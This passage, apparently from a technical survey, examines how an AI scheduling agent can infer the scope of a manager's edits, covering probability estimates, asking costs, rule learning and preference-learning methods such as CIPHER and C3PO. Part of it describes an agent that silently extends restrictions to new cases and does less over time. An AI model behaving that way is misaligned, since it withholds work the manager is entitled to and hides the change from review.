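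Later work, such as *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026), also trains language models on edits. Tucker and colleagues hoped that coactive learning would let a model adapt to one person, but their summarization experiment used around 80,000 comparisons. A manager who edited ten tool calls every day would take about 22 years to make that many.

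## How far a single edit should reach

A manager who moves an interview from 09:00 to 10:30 may want another scheduled within the hour, long before the agent has enough edits to learn from. The agent has to decide from one edit what to propose for the next finalist, and perhaps for a budget meeting next week. It can do this by assigning a probability to each explanation of the edit and weighing the harm of a wrong guess against the inconvenience of asking the manager.

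### What carries forward without any guessing

The agent can be certain that the new time applies to everything about this interview, including anything it set up before the edit. If it had booked a room from 09:00 to 10:00 and set a reminder for 08:45, it should move the booking to 10:30 and the reminder to 10:15. If the room is taken at 10:30, the agent should find another room rather than move the interview back to 09:00.

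### Scope as a hypothesis

Whether the manager would also want later starts elsewhere depends on which explanation is right. Suppose that after the edit the agent gives the four explanations these probabilities, which are invented for illustration:

| Explanation | Probability | Avoid 09:00 for the next finalist? | Avoid 09:00 for unrelated meetings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The slot clashes | 0.35 | No | No |
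| This attendee needs a later time | 0.15 | No | No |
| All these interviews should start later | 0.30 | Yes | No |
| No meetings before 10:00 | 0.20 | Yes | Yes |
| Total for "Yes" | | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The preference applies to the next interview with probability 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50, and to unrelated meetings with probability 0.20. Suppose a wrong choice carries a loss of 1, whether the agent avoids 09:00 needlessly or proposes it when the manager doesn't want it. Asking a question carries a loss of 0.25 and always gets a correct answer.

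| What the agent does | Expected cost for the next finalist | Expected cost for an unrelated meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids 09:00 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Treats 09:00 as acceptable | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Asks first | 0.25 | 0.25 |

So the agent should ask about the next interview and leave other meetings alone. With these penalties, asking is best whenever the probability is between 0.25 and 0.75.

Before asking the human, the agent should look for evidence it can get on its own. If it could rule out a clash at 09:00, the other three explanations, which have a combined probability of 0.65, would be the only ones left. Dividing by 0.65 gives a probability of 0.77 that the edit extends to the next interview and 0.31 that it extends to other meetings. The agent would then avoid 09:00 for the next finalist without asking, and would ask only about other meetings.

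### A second early interview

Suppose the agent had already proposed 09:00 for a second finalist on another day, and the manager reviews that call next. If the manager made the first edit because of a clash or the first attendee, there is little reason to change the second call, so the agent puts the chance of an edit at 0.05. If the manager dislikes early interviews or early meetings in general, the agent puts the chance at 0.8.

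To update, the agent multiplies each probability by the chance of what it then observed, and divides by the total.

| Explanation | Before | Chance of an edit | Product | After an edit | Chance of approval | Product | After an approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.0175 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Attendee | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.0075 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| These interviews | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
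| All meetings | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.425 | 1 | | 0.60 | 1 |

(Strictly, the first two chances of approval should be 0.95, but this gives the same answers to two decimal places.)

If the manager edits the second interview too, the probability that the preference applies to the next interview rises to 0.40/0.425, or about 0.94. The probability that it applies to other meetings rises to 0.16/0.425, or about 0.38. The agent should then avoid 09:00 for the remaining finalists without asking, and ask about other meetings when one comes up.

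If the manager approves the second interview unedited, the figures fall to about 0.17 and 0.07, and the agent can keep proposing 09:00 to everyone. This assumes a fairly attentive manager. If someone who minded early interviews would still approve one four times out of five, the first figure would fall only to 0.44, and the agent should still ask.

The two reviews also have to be separate evidence. If both interviews were on the same morning, one clash could explain both edits. If that raises the chance of an edit under the slot explanation from 0.05 to 0.5, the figure for the next interview falls from 0.94 to 0.69, and the agent should ask after all.

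### How the costs change the answer

The two kinds of wrong choice rarely cost the same. Let *p* be the probability that the preference applies, *o* the cost of overgeneralizing, *u* the cost of undergeneralizing and *q* the cost of a question. Applying the preference has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*o*, and ignoring it costs *pu*. Asking is cheapest when

*q*/*u* < *p* < 1 − *q*/*o*

In the table below, each cell gives the best choice for the next interview, then for other meetings.

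| Costs | After one edit | After a second edit | After an approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *o* = 1, *u* = 1, *q* = 0.25 | Ask; ignore | Apply; ask | Ignore; ignore |
| Cheaper question, *q* = 0.10 | Ask; ask | Apply; ask | Ask; ignore |
| Dearer question, *q* = 0.40 | Ask; ignore | Apply; ignore | Ignore; ignore |
| A missed preference costs more, *u* = 3 | Ask; ask | Apply; ask | Ask; ignore |
| A needless late start costs little, *o* = 0.3 | Apply; ignore | Apply; apply | Ignore; ignore |

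In the last row, the agent never asks. A needless 10:30 start does so little harm that a question isn't worth the interruption.

This way of deciding is older than language models. Horvitz illustrated similar ideas in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* with LookOut, a program for scheduling and managing meetings. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) describes the classic version as a choice between doing nothing, opening a dialogue and acting automatically. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to language models, which weighed the expected gain from a question against the user's effort in answering it. Across four kinds of task, including flight booking and medical diagnosis, this matched or beat the best hand-tuned baselines.

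A question can also be more trouble than the mistake it prevents. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) points out that acting first may be best when the user can easily correct the result. Its method, REVOIR, simulates what would happen with and without a question. On a set of household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences, against 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask for clarification, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did around 6% better than always asking.

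Corrections are easy at an approval step, so the agent can learn what the manager wants by proposing an action instead of asking. Suppose a wrong proposal has a loss of 0.2 if the manager fixes it and 1 if the manager misses it. If the manager catches nine wrong proposals in ten, the average loss from a wrong proposal is 0.28. A guess about the next interview is as likely to be wrong as right, so its expected loss is 0.14, and the agent should propose a time. If the manager catches only half, the expected loss is 0.30 and asking is worthwhile again.

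The agent would still have to choose which time to propose. It would learn more by proposing 09:00, because a manager who minds early interviews will probably change it, while almost any manager will approve 10:30. But a manager who has just moved an interview from 09:00 may see another 09:00 proposal as careless, so a short note with the proposal could help.

These calculations cover one decision at a time, a limit that Zhou and colleagues also see in Horvitz's model, but an answer may be useful for months. If five unrelated early meetings are coming up, and the agent would learn nothing from the manager's reviews of them, ignoring the possible preference has an expected loss of 5 × 0.20 = 1.0, compared with 0.25 for asking one question. Since the agent has to ask about the next interview anyway, it could ask whether the later start is for this interview only, for all the finalists or for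 every meeting, which the manager can answer in a word.

Repeated questions can become a burden, though. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, says Claude is "more annoying and less useful" when it asks more clarifying questions than a simple task needs.

### When several edits look alike

Suppose the manager has now moved three early meetings, all of them interviews with finalists. Whether the agent can conclude that the manager minds only early interviews depends on how those three meetings reached the manager. The reason to conclude it is that if the manager minded other early meetings too, at least one of the three would probably have been something else.

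Cognitive scientists call the reasoning behind it the size principle. If somebody picks examples at random from a set of *N* things, each example has a probability of 1/*N*, and *n* independent examples have a probability of 1/*Nⁿ*. The examples are therefore more probable if they came from a smaller set that contains them all than from a larger one. Suppose the month has 40 early meetings, and 10 of them are interviews with finalists. Three random examples that are all interviews are (40/10)³ = 64 times as probable if the preference covers only interviews as if it covers all 40 early meetings.

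But the manager didn't choose these examples. The agent was booking only interviews, so the manager could edit only interviews. Somebody who hated every early meeting would have made the same three edits, so the edits don't favor either explanation. That is why the calculation above gave both a 0.8 chance of an edit, and why the odds between them stayed at 3 to 2. If the agent had applied the size principle to those two edits, it would have multiplied the odds by 16, to 24 to 1. Without having proposed any other meetings, it would have been almost certain that they could start early.

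The principle does apply if the manager goes through the whole calendar unprompted and moves three early meetings, all of them interviews. It can also apply when the manager offers examples to show the agent what they mean. Even then the agent should be careful, because a manager who gives three examples may not mean to exclude everything else. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the principle more often when they knew the examples came from the set in question, but still not consistently.

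The new values are different, because the manager chooses them. Suppose the manager moved the three interviews to 10:30, 11:00 and 10:30. A preference for starting between 10:30 and 11:30 allows three half-hour start times, and a preference for starting between 10:00 and 16:30 allows fourteen. If the manager picked at random from the allowed times, these edits would be about 100 times as probable under the narrower preference. The actual evidence is weaker, because people tend to pick the nearest time that works.

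### The most specific rule that covers the edits

Researchers who study code have a more mechanical way to generalize from edits. Developers often make the same kind of change in many places, and a tool can work out the rule from a few examples. The usual technique, anti-unification, finds the most specific pattern that covers two pieces of code by keeping what they share and leaving a hole wherever they differ. In an example from *Identifying change patterns in software history* (2013), `foo(x,y,a)` and `foo(x,y,b)` become `foo(x,y,□)`.

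Rolim, Soares and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Quick Fixes from Code Repositories*, used this on edits. Their tool, Revisar, finds one pattern for the code before the edits and another for the code after them. It then checks that every hole in the second pattern takes the same values as some hole in the first. For two of the manager's edits, with the parameters in the order attendee, start, duration and video, this gives:

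| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First edit | `("Ana", 09:00, 60, true)` | `("Ana", 10:30, 60, true)` |
| Second edit | `("Ben", 09:00, 60, true)` | `("Ben", 10:30, 60, true)` |
| Most specific rule | `(□, 09:00, 60, true)` | `(□, 10:30, 60, true)` |

The rule covers any attendee, but only hour-long video meetings that the agent proposes for 09:00. It doesn't distinguish interviews from other hour-long video meetings, because the call has no parameter for meeting purpose. After only the first edit, the most specific rule has no holes, so it covers only an exact repeat of that call. An agent that always used the most specific rule would almost certainly undergeneralize from one edit.

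The method can also generalize too much. Suppose the manager moves a half-hour budget meeting without video from 09:30 to 10:30. The three edits now have different start times, lengths and video settings, so the "before" pattern consists only of holes. The rule would move every meeting to 10:30, including one at 14:00, because the method can't represent any condition between "exactly 09:00" and "any time". *Overwatch* (2022), which describes a tool that learns from sequences of code edits, reports that some kinds of anti-unification produce overly general patterns like this. Its own method also keeps conditions on what can fill a hole. An agent would need the condition "before 10:00", which is one of the features from the robotics methods.

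Sometimes no rule of this form exists. If the manager moves Ana's interview to 10:30 and Ben's to 11:30, a rule covering both edits needs a hole for the new start time, and no hole in the "before" pattern takes those two values. Rolim and colleagues prove that Revisar finds a rule of this kind whenever one exists, but here none does, so it would put the edits in separate groups. But "no meetings before 10:00" explains both. Revisar's rules have to predict what the manager will type, while the agent mainly has to know which times to avoid.

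A language model can supply the concept the pattern lacks. *SPELL* (Ramos, Gamboa and colleagues, 2026) used anti-unification to get a first set of rules for moving programs from one software library to another, then had a language-model agent refine and combine them. It produced correct scripts in 61.6% of single attempts across nine tasks, but it had an average of 87 checked examples per task, while the manager has made two or three edits.

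### Edits that restrict and edits that permit

The narrowest rule is more useful when a mistake could do serious harm. Suppose the agent proposes to send its notes on a finalist to four colleagues and an outside recruiter, and the manager deletes the recruiter, which restricts what the agent does. For another finalist, the agent proposes only the four colleagues, and the manager adds the recruiter, which permits more. The question is whether the agent should apply both edits equally broadly.

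The agent has good reason to carry the restriction further. If it wrongly leaves the recruiter out next time, the recruiter asks for the notes and gets them a day late. If it wrongly includes the recruiter, confidential notes leave the company and nobody can get them back.

The earlier calculation gives this result without any special rule. Suppose the loss is 20 for a leak, 1 for withholding the notes needlessly and still 0.25 for a question. If *p* is the probability that the recruiter may see the next set of notes, sending them has an expected loss of 20(1 − *p*). The agent should send them without asking only if *p* is above 0.9875, and it can withhold them without asking if *p* is below 0.25. A single permitting edit will rarely raise *p* above 0.9875, but a single restricting edit could easily lower it below 0.25.

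Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should similarly be more cautious about instructions that unlock behavior than about instructions to be more conservative. Suppose a message in the user's turn is presented as coming from the company that set up the application, and Claude can't verify this. Claude can still follow a request in it to stop cursing, because it would do that for any user, but a request for more freedom needs more trust. The same reasoning applies when an agent doesn't know who edited its action. It can usually accept a tighter limit from anyone, but it should know who made the edit before accepting a looser one.

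In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) built the asymmetry into a permission system called ConLeash. They object to the common "Always Allow" button because it allows every call to a tool, whatever values the call contains. A user who clicks it for a file search in a sales folder also allows a search of the whole home directory. ConLeash instead offers permissions of different widths, such as the current file or the folder above it, and asks again when a call goes beyond the one the user chose. Users can also set prohibitions, which override every permission.

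Narrow permissions don't have to mean constant prompts. In recorded sequences of tool calls, ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless calls through without a prompt and caught 99.4% of the calls that went too far. In 50 real sessions, it caught 278 of 291. Sixteen people who tried it granted lasting permissions 3.5 times as often when the permissions had limits like these.

Another approach is to predict what the user would allow. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which of their data an assistant could share in various situations, and trained a system to predict the answers. The system was right 66.9% of the time without any history from the user, and one to four earlier queries improved this by 10.8%, so a few decisions evidently reveal a good deal. Its overall accuracy was 85.1%. That is about one mistake in seven, which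 might be tolerable for meeting times but would be far too many for confidential notes. People's permission decisions often depend on context, as *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes, so a confident prediction in one setting may fail in another.

The asymmetry also causes problems, because restrictions can do harm. If the manager removes the legal department from one email and the agent stops copying them in, the company may miss a deadline. An agent that extends every restriction but no permission will also do less and less over time.

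A restriction that is too broad is also hard to discover. Once the agent silently stops proposing something, the manager has nothing to approve or edit, so the agent never gets the evidence that would correct its mistake. A permission that is too narrow is easier to notice, because the agent keeps asking and the manager can widen it.

Many edits both restrict the agent and endorse an alternative. Moving an interview to 10:30, for example, rules out one time and endorses another. Even adding a recipient can be a restriction, if the manager means that the agent must never send such an email without copying that person.

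Treating restrictions and permissions differently therefore makes most sense when an edit limits the agent's authority or a mistake would be hard to undo. In those situations, the agent should extend a restriction to similar cases and tell the manager it has done so, so that the manager can object. It should apply a permission only to the case the manager approved, until the manager widens it. For edits to start times and subject lines, the ordinary calculation is enough.

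### What benchmarks test

Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 test whether models can fill in the parameters of a tool call from a user's earlier choices. One of the first, PEToolBench from *PEToolLLM* (2025), covered requests that need a single tool.

Yoon, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling*, built a harder one with 4,695 test items. A user who has booked cheap restaurants and compact cars might ask for a flight without naming a class, and the agent should choose economy. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are well behind today's best. They also tested PREFINE, their own method, in which a model writes down a guess about the user's preference after each session and checks it against everything the user has done so far. These are average scores out of 100 for requests that gave no other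 clues:

| How often the right value appears in the user's history | Models given the full history | Models with PREFINE |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly | 49.2 | 77.6 |
| Once | 39.2 | 71.7 |
| Never | 17.5 | 32.3 |

In a separate comparison on three of the models, guesses scored 57.9 with the check and 21.5 without it. Rewriting the guesses up to five times without a check lowered the score to 13.4. An agent that explains an edit should likewise compare its explanation with the manager's other edits and approvals before relying on it.

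The middle row comes closest to learning from one edit. But every user in this benchmark has a lasting preference, and the choices that support it always outnumber those that conflict with it. An agent that infers a lasting preference from every choice would therefore never be penalized for mistaking a one-time conflict for a rule.

*UserToolBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether models ask when they should. A model should fill in a missing detail if the user's history settles it, and otherwise ask. GPT-5.4 did best of nine models on requests with missing details, but was right only 42.2% of the time. Qwen 3.6 Plus got 58.0% of simple single-tool requests right but only 19.5% of those with missing details, so skill with tools doesn't guarantee skill at handling missing information. To be scored as right, a model had to match one reference answer, even where others might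 be acceptable. A longer history didn't always help. GPT-5.4 fell from 52.1% in the first third of the interactions to 31.3% in the last, although Gemini 3.5 Flash improved. The paper leaves temporary exceptions, which would include a fire drill at 09:00, to future work.

None of these benchmarks includes a person editing a proposed call, and no published benchmark appears to measure how far agents generalize from an edit. A simple test could show an agent the manager's change from 09:00 to 10:30 in two versions, one with a clash in the calendar and one without, and then ask it to schedule the next interview. An agent that responds identically in both versions hasn't used the evidence about why the manager made the change. The scoring would have to penalize needless questions as well as wrong times, or an agent could score well by asking about everything.

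## Keeping an inferred preference in the contexts it came from

Experiments with edited text, rather than tool calls, show how much harm a preference can do when a model applies it in the wrong context. Researchers published two methods in 2024 for limiting a preference to the contexts where it applies. CIPHER records the preference each edit seems to show and adds it to the prompt only for similar tasks. C3PO trains the model to follow a piece of feedback on requests where it applies and to answer other requests as it did before. Both used models far weaker than today's, and later studies have revised some of the conclusions.

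### A round of CIPHER

In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) studied a writing assistant whose user edits its drafts. Their framework, PRELUDE, assumes that a hidden preference explains the edits, that this preference can depend on the context, and that the user would correct the agent least if it knew the preference. The agent tries to keep the total amount of editing low over many rounds.

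The language model itself never changes. Training a separate model for every user would be expensive and could invalidate the original model's safety testing. Users can also read and correct a preference written in words.

CIPHER is the method they built on this framework. Suppose the agent has already written several emails for the manager, who now asks for one to a finalist. A round then has six steps:

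1. The agent converts the request into a vector, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts on similar subjects. It finds the earlier requests with the closest vectors and retrieves the preferences stored with them.
2. If it retrieves more than one, the model merges them into a short phrase that keeps what most of them share, such as "brief, friendly, no jargon".
3. The model writes the email with this phrase in its prompt.
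4. The manager edits the email or leaves it alone.
5. If the edit cost is above a small threshold, the model compares the two versions and states in a few words which preference would explain the change.
6. The agent stores the new phrase with the vector of the request.

If the manager changed almost nothing, the agent skips step 5 and stores the phrase it had used to write the email. Gao and colleagues added this rule because the agent probably had the preference right in such cases, but a model that compares two nearly identical emails will conclude that the user has no preference.

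The rule works if the manager reads every draft. If the manager approves drafts without checking them, the agent stores an old preference with a new request that it may not suit, and can retrieve it in later rounds. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning from feedback in words, warns that poor entries in an agent's memory can spread mistakes.

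Nothing in the stored phrase limits its scope. In step 5, CIPHER even prompts for the user's "generic preference". Only the vector determines which later requests the phrase affects.

### Two hundred rounds with a simulated user

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summarizing documents and writing emails from notes, with 200 rounds of each. GPT-4 wrote the drafts and also played the user, whose preference depended on the document's source. There were five sources for the summaries and four for the emails. The simulated user wanted encyclopedia pages summarized as brief bullet points, news as playful stories for young children, and movie reviews as questions and answers. Emails to friends had to be informal, while reports to superiors needed a professional greeting and closing. The agent could read each document but wasn't told its source.

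The simulated user first judged whether a draft met the preference and edited it only if it didn't. Without this first step, GPT-4 edited every draft, including good ones.

The table gives the total edit cost in tokens over 200 rounds, averaged over three runs. MPNET and BERT are the small language models that produced the vectors. Both versions of CIPHER shown here retrieved five preferences at a time.

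| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for all contexts, from the first five rounds | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One preference for all contexts, revised every round | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits in the prompt (MPNET) | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER (MPNET) | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| CIPHER (BERT) | 35,811 | 8,391 |
| True preference supplied | 6,573 | 1,851 |

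On summaries, an agent that learned a single preference for every context did worse than one that learned nothing. The user had to change about 241 tokens per summary when the agent learned nothing, and about 326 or 290 when it learned a single preference. Gao and colleagues suggest that a stated preference pushes the model further from its neutral style, so a wrong preference creates more editing work than no preference. For example, a plain paragraph about a film is probably easier to turn into questions and answers than a fairy tale about it.

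The preference learned from the first five rounds gave the worst result, but that result is also the least certain. Its standard deviation across runs was 17,466, slightly more than the gap between that method and no learning. The other single-preference method had a standard deviation of only 2,210, so its result is better evidence of harm.

On emails, both single-preference methods did better than no learning, probably because the email preferences conflicted less. They differed mainly in tone, whereas a summary can't be both a list of bullet points and a children's story. The harm from ignoring context therefore depends on how much the person's preferences differ. If a manager wants late starts for nearly all meetings, applying that preference to all of them does little harm.

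CIPHER reduced the edit cost by almost a third on summaries and by 73% on emails. An agent that already has the true preference gives the best possible result, and CIPHER achieved about 37% of that agent's reduction on summaries and 78% on emails.

The email result is weak evidence for keeping preferences in their contexts, because only about 26% of the past emails the agent retrieved came from the same source as the new one. With four sources, random choice would get 25%. CIPHER must have avoided most of those edits in some other way, perhaps because its short merged phrases suited several kinds of email at once. Matching contexts probably did help on summaries, where 76% of the documents retrieved by the best version came from the right source.

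Some stored phrases also seem to include preferences from other contexts. In round 19, the phrase for an encyclopedia page included a question-and-answer style, which the user wanted only for movie reviews. The phrases for paper abstracts, which the user wanted as tweets with emojis, mentioned bullet points in rounds 20, 111 and 193, with almost identical wording in the last two. When the user accepts a draft based on such a phrase, the agent stores the phrase again, including the preference that doesn't belong.

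However, the most common failures came from step 5. The model often missed that the user wanted short sentences or a story told in the second person, even when the edits made this clear. Merging the retrieved preferences then made them more general. If some specified "second-person narrative" and others only "narrative", the agent often kept "narrative".

A small evaluation with people supports CIPHER's advantage on summaries. Seven people compared 15 pairs of summaries. In 73% of the pairs, the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to the one from the method that puts past edits in the prompt. CIPHER's summaries lost most comparisons with those written from the true preference. In a separate test, three people edited a mix of 20 summaries. They left 60% of CIPHER's unedited, compared with 77% of those written from the true preference. But the researchers told them which preference to enforce,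 so the test doesn't show how well CIPHER infers people's own preferences.

### Later tests with newer models and real people

*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) identified several problems with the PRELUDE experiments. Some preferences, such as "clear", described how a language model writes anyway, and four of the five summary preferences included a word like "brief" or "concise". A draft that met only part of a preference could pass without edits, so the agent had no reason to improve it. Edit cost was also a noisy measure, because a model given the same preference twice could produce drafts that needed very different amounts of editing.

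In PROSE, the paper's own method, the model tests an inferred preference by using it to write a text and comparing that text with the user's. It revises the preference up to five times, then splits it into parts, such as "use emojis" and "be sharply critical", and drops the parts that the user's earlier texts don't support.

They tested PROSE with four models, including GPT-4o. On a scale where 0 means no preference in the prompt and 100 means the true preference, CIPHER scored about 40 and PROSE about 73. Better prompts account for much of the gap, since a version with PROSE's prompts but only a single guess, much like CIPHER, scored 61. Showing the model only the user's past texts scored 84, and adding PROSE raised that to 88. A written preference is easier for a person to check than many examples, but it can lose information that the examples contain.

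Dropping unsupported parts added only 1.7 points in PROSE, far less than PREFINE's check added in the tool-call tests. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues explain that these parts rarely contradicted the user's real preference. An unnecessary note to be concise does little damage to an email, but one to avoid 09:00 changes every early meeting the agent applies it to.

The PROSE experiments don't test whether a model can tell which contexts a preference applies to. The model always knew which set of preferences a task belonged to, and the researchers treated working out the context as a separate problem. The simulated user also wrote each text from scratch instead of editing a draft.

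Simulated users are a weakness in all these experiments. Jeong and colleagues, who studied clinicians' edits, point out that the edits in PRELUDE weren't based on how real people edit. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) asked GPT-4o and 30 people to adapt summaries for an audience, such as children or busy managers, while a system tried to learn from the edits. The system either showed the model up to five past edits or kept a running list of preferences in words. Neither version matched preferences to contexts.

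With the simulated users, both versions needed only a single edit to beat a system without learning, then stopped improving. With real people, only the list of preferences led to significant improvement over time. Gröner and Chiou hesitate to call it the better method, because only eight people used it and all of them seemed to be just deleting sentences, perhaps from fatigue.

People and the simulated users also edited differently. For an audience of children, the people's versions averaged 88 tokens and GPT-4o's averaged 157. One inferred preference was correct that the user had shortened the summary significantly, but it didn't include the length of either version, and later summaries didn't get shorter. A note that the manager prefers later interviews would be just as vague without the two times.

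CIPHER also has no way to delete or revise a stored preference. If the manager stops minding early interviews, the old phrases stay in memory, and the agent can keep retrieving them. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an agent that revises its record of the user's preferences as they change, for example when someone has a new favorite drink. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* uses the PRELUDE setting but compares ways of training the model itself.

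### Training a model to limit one piece of feedback

C3PO, the method that Stephan and colleagues proposed in *RLVF*, starts from a sentence of feedback and changes the model's weights. One of their examples asks the model to answer specific Python coding questions with only a code snippet and no explanation. From this sentence, GPT-4 produces categories of related requests, and then individual requests of two kinds:

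- In-scope requests, such as "Write a basic Queue class in Python."
- Near-scope requests, which only look related, such as "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?"

The researchers add unrelated requests from an existing collection, such as a question about when the Haitian revolution began. The model answers every request without the feedback, then revises its answers to the in-scope requests to follow the feedback. This gives a pair of answers to each in-scope request, one better than the other, without anyone having to write or rate examples.

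Training then minimizes a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the desired behavior. It has three parts:

*L* = *L*(in-scope pairs) + *λ*₁*L*(unrelated answers) + *λ*₂*L*(near-scope answers)

The first part teaches the model to follow the feedback. Let *r*⁺ be the probability the model now gives to the revised answer, divided by the probability it gave before training, and let *r*⁻ be the same ratio for the original answer. The loss for one pair is

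−log[*r*⁺ / (*r*⁺ + *r*⁻)]

Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the revised answer's probability and halves the original's, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.22. This formula is a rewritten form of direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train on pairs of answers.

The other two parts of the loss rise when the model becomes less likely to give its original answers to unrelated or near-scope requests. The weights *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set how much each part counts. Without these parts, the loss would not depend on how the model answers a question about Julia, and the model could reduce the loss by answering everything with code.

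Stephan and colleagues tested C3PO on Mistral 7B, a small model, with 100 pieces of feedback. They measured how much better the model followed the feedback on in-scope requests after C3PO, and how much its behavior changed on near-scope and unrelated requests. A perfect method would score 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second.

| Method | Follows the feedback in scope | Changes behavior outside it |
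|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Training with only the first part of the loss | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

C3PO reduced unwanted changes from 0.503 to 0.150 compared with putting the feedback in the prompt. That is a reduction of about 70%, although the paper's abstract gives 30%. But with C3PO, the model followed the feedback somewhat less where it applied, scoring 0.563 instead of 0.677. A stricter version, which tried to preserve the probability of every possible next word on requests where the feedback didn't apply, made the model noticeably worse at following the feedback.

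Newer models benefit more from a simple instruction. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave models a memory of a user's preferences, such as a humorous tone, and asked them to write formal messages to people such as tax officials and loan officers. Gemini 3 Pro applied 86% of the preferences it should have left out. Telling it to use only suitable preferences cut this to 13%, and it still applied 85% of the suitable ones, down from 89%. For GPT-5.2, the same instruction cut unsuitable uses from 41% to 22% with almost no loss of suitable ones. The two studies measure different things, but the instruction had a much smaller side effect here than reasoning about scope did with Mistral 7B.

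*More Than a Score* (2026) describes recent methods of training with verbal feedback, which combine written critiques with numerical rewards while the model is learning, instead of preparing a fixed set of examples first.

More basically, C3PO would be hard to use on a silent edit because it needs a sentence of feedback that makes the scope reasonably clear, and the manager only changed 09:00 to 10:30. An agent would have to write that sentence itself. If it wrote "This manager wants finalist interviews to start later" when the real reason was a scheduling clash, C3PO would train the model to apply the wrong rule, using budget meetings as near-scope examples.

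### Similar requests with different reasons

CIPHER's similarity-based retrieval also can't supply the missing reason, so the agent can apply a preference too broadly or too narrowly. Suppose the manager moved Ana's interview to 10:30 because Ana was flying in that morning. A request to schedule Ben's interview has almost the same wording, so the agent retrieves a preference for later starts, even though Ben lives nearby. If the manager instead moved Ana's interview to avoid meetings before 10:00, the preference should also apply to a budget meeting. But a budget meeting looks quite different from an interview, so the agent may not retrieve the preference and may propose 09:00 again.

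In Gao and colleagues' tests, the agent sometimes retrieved preferences from the wrong source when the subjects were similar, such as preferences for movie reviews when it was working on an encyclopedia page about film. A single wrong match usually did little harm, because merging kept only what most of the five retrieved preferences shared. That protection would fail if the manager had moved five interviews for five different reasons, since all five stored preferences might be for a later start.

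Retrieval can also miss the one statement that matters. In an example from *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences* (2026), a user who needed a jacket recommendation had said they wore only vegan clothing made from sustainable materials. The system's top match was an unrelated request for philosophical advice.

Sometimes two requests differ only in a detail that changes what the person wants. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a researcher who wants help focusing on classical methods in a paper with Dr. Chen, because of past disagreements, but welcomes computational methods in a paper with Dr. Park. Both requests are about the same kind of task, so a measure of topic may treat them as interchangeable. Kim and colleagues gave ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a history of eight sessions and asked which preference applied to a new request. No model exceeded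 50% precision or 65% recall, meaning that at least half of what each model inferred was wrong or irrelevant, and it missed at least a third of what the user wanted.

In *Beyond Similarity*, Sun, Xu and Li (2026) chose rules by whether their conditions held rather than by whether they were relevant. They tested this on written policies, not personal preferences. When a model revised biased sentences to meet Wikipedia's neutrality policy, it fixed 68% of the violations with rules chosen this way and 61% with the best version that retrieved similar passages. An agent can do the same with preferences only if it stores each one with its condition, which CIPHER doesn't do.

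Even when a model is given both the preference and the circumstances, it often applies the preference where it doesn't suit them. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 1,227 pairs of situations. The stored preference and the request were the same in both situations, but the preference suited only one. For example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. In one version they have plenty of credit, and in the other they can afford only coffee from a self-serve urn. In the second version, Claude Opus 5 told the user to skip the urn and get coffee at another shop later.

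When the models wrote their own answers, they used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of the pairs, and got both answers right in only 4% to 18%. A relevance filter didn't help, because it marked the preference as relevant to both situations in 98.6% of the pairs. For example, a coffee preference is relevant to any coffee order, regardless of what the user can afford. A stricter instruction lowered GPT-6 Astra's rate of using the preference in both situations from 71% to 54%, but raised its rate of getting both answers right from 18% to only 27%.

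These figures leave out answers that offered one option in case the preference applied and another in case it didn't. Offering the manager both 09:00 and 10:30 might be a good response for an agent scheduling Ben's interview.

The models did much better when they chose from four written replies. Claude Opus 5 was right in both situations in 66% of the pairs, compared with 9% when it wrote its own answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that having the alternatives in view may make it clearer to a model that it can set the preference aside. Choosing a start time is closer to picking from a list than to writing advice, so an agent might do better with tool calls than the models did with written answers. It could also list 09:00 and 10:30 as candidates and check each against the information it has about Ben before proposing one, though nobody has tested whether this works for edited calls.

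## Remembered corrections applied too widely or not at all

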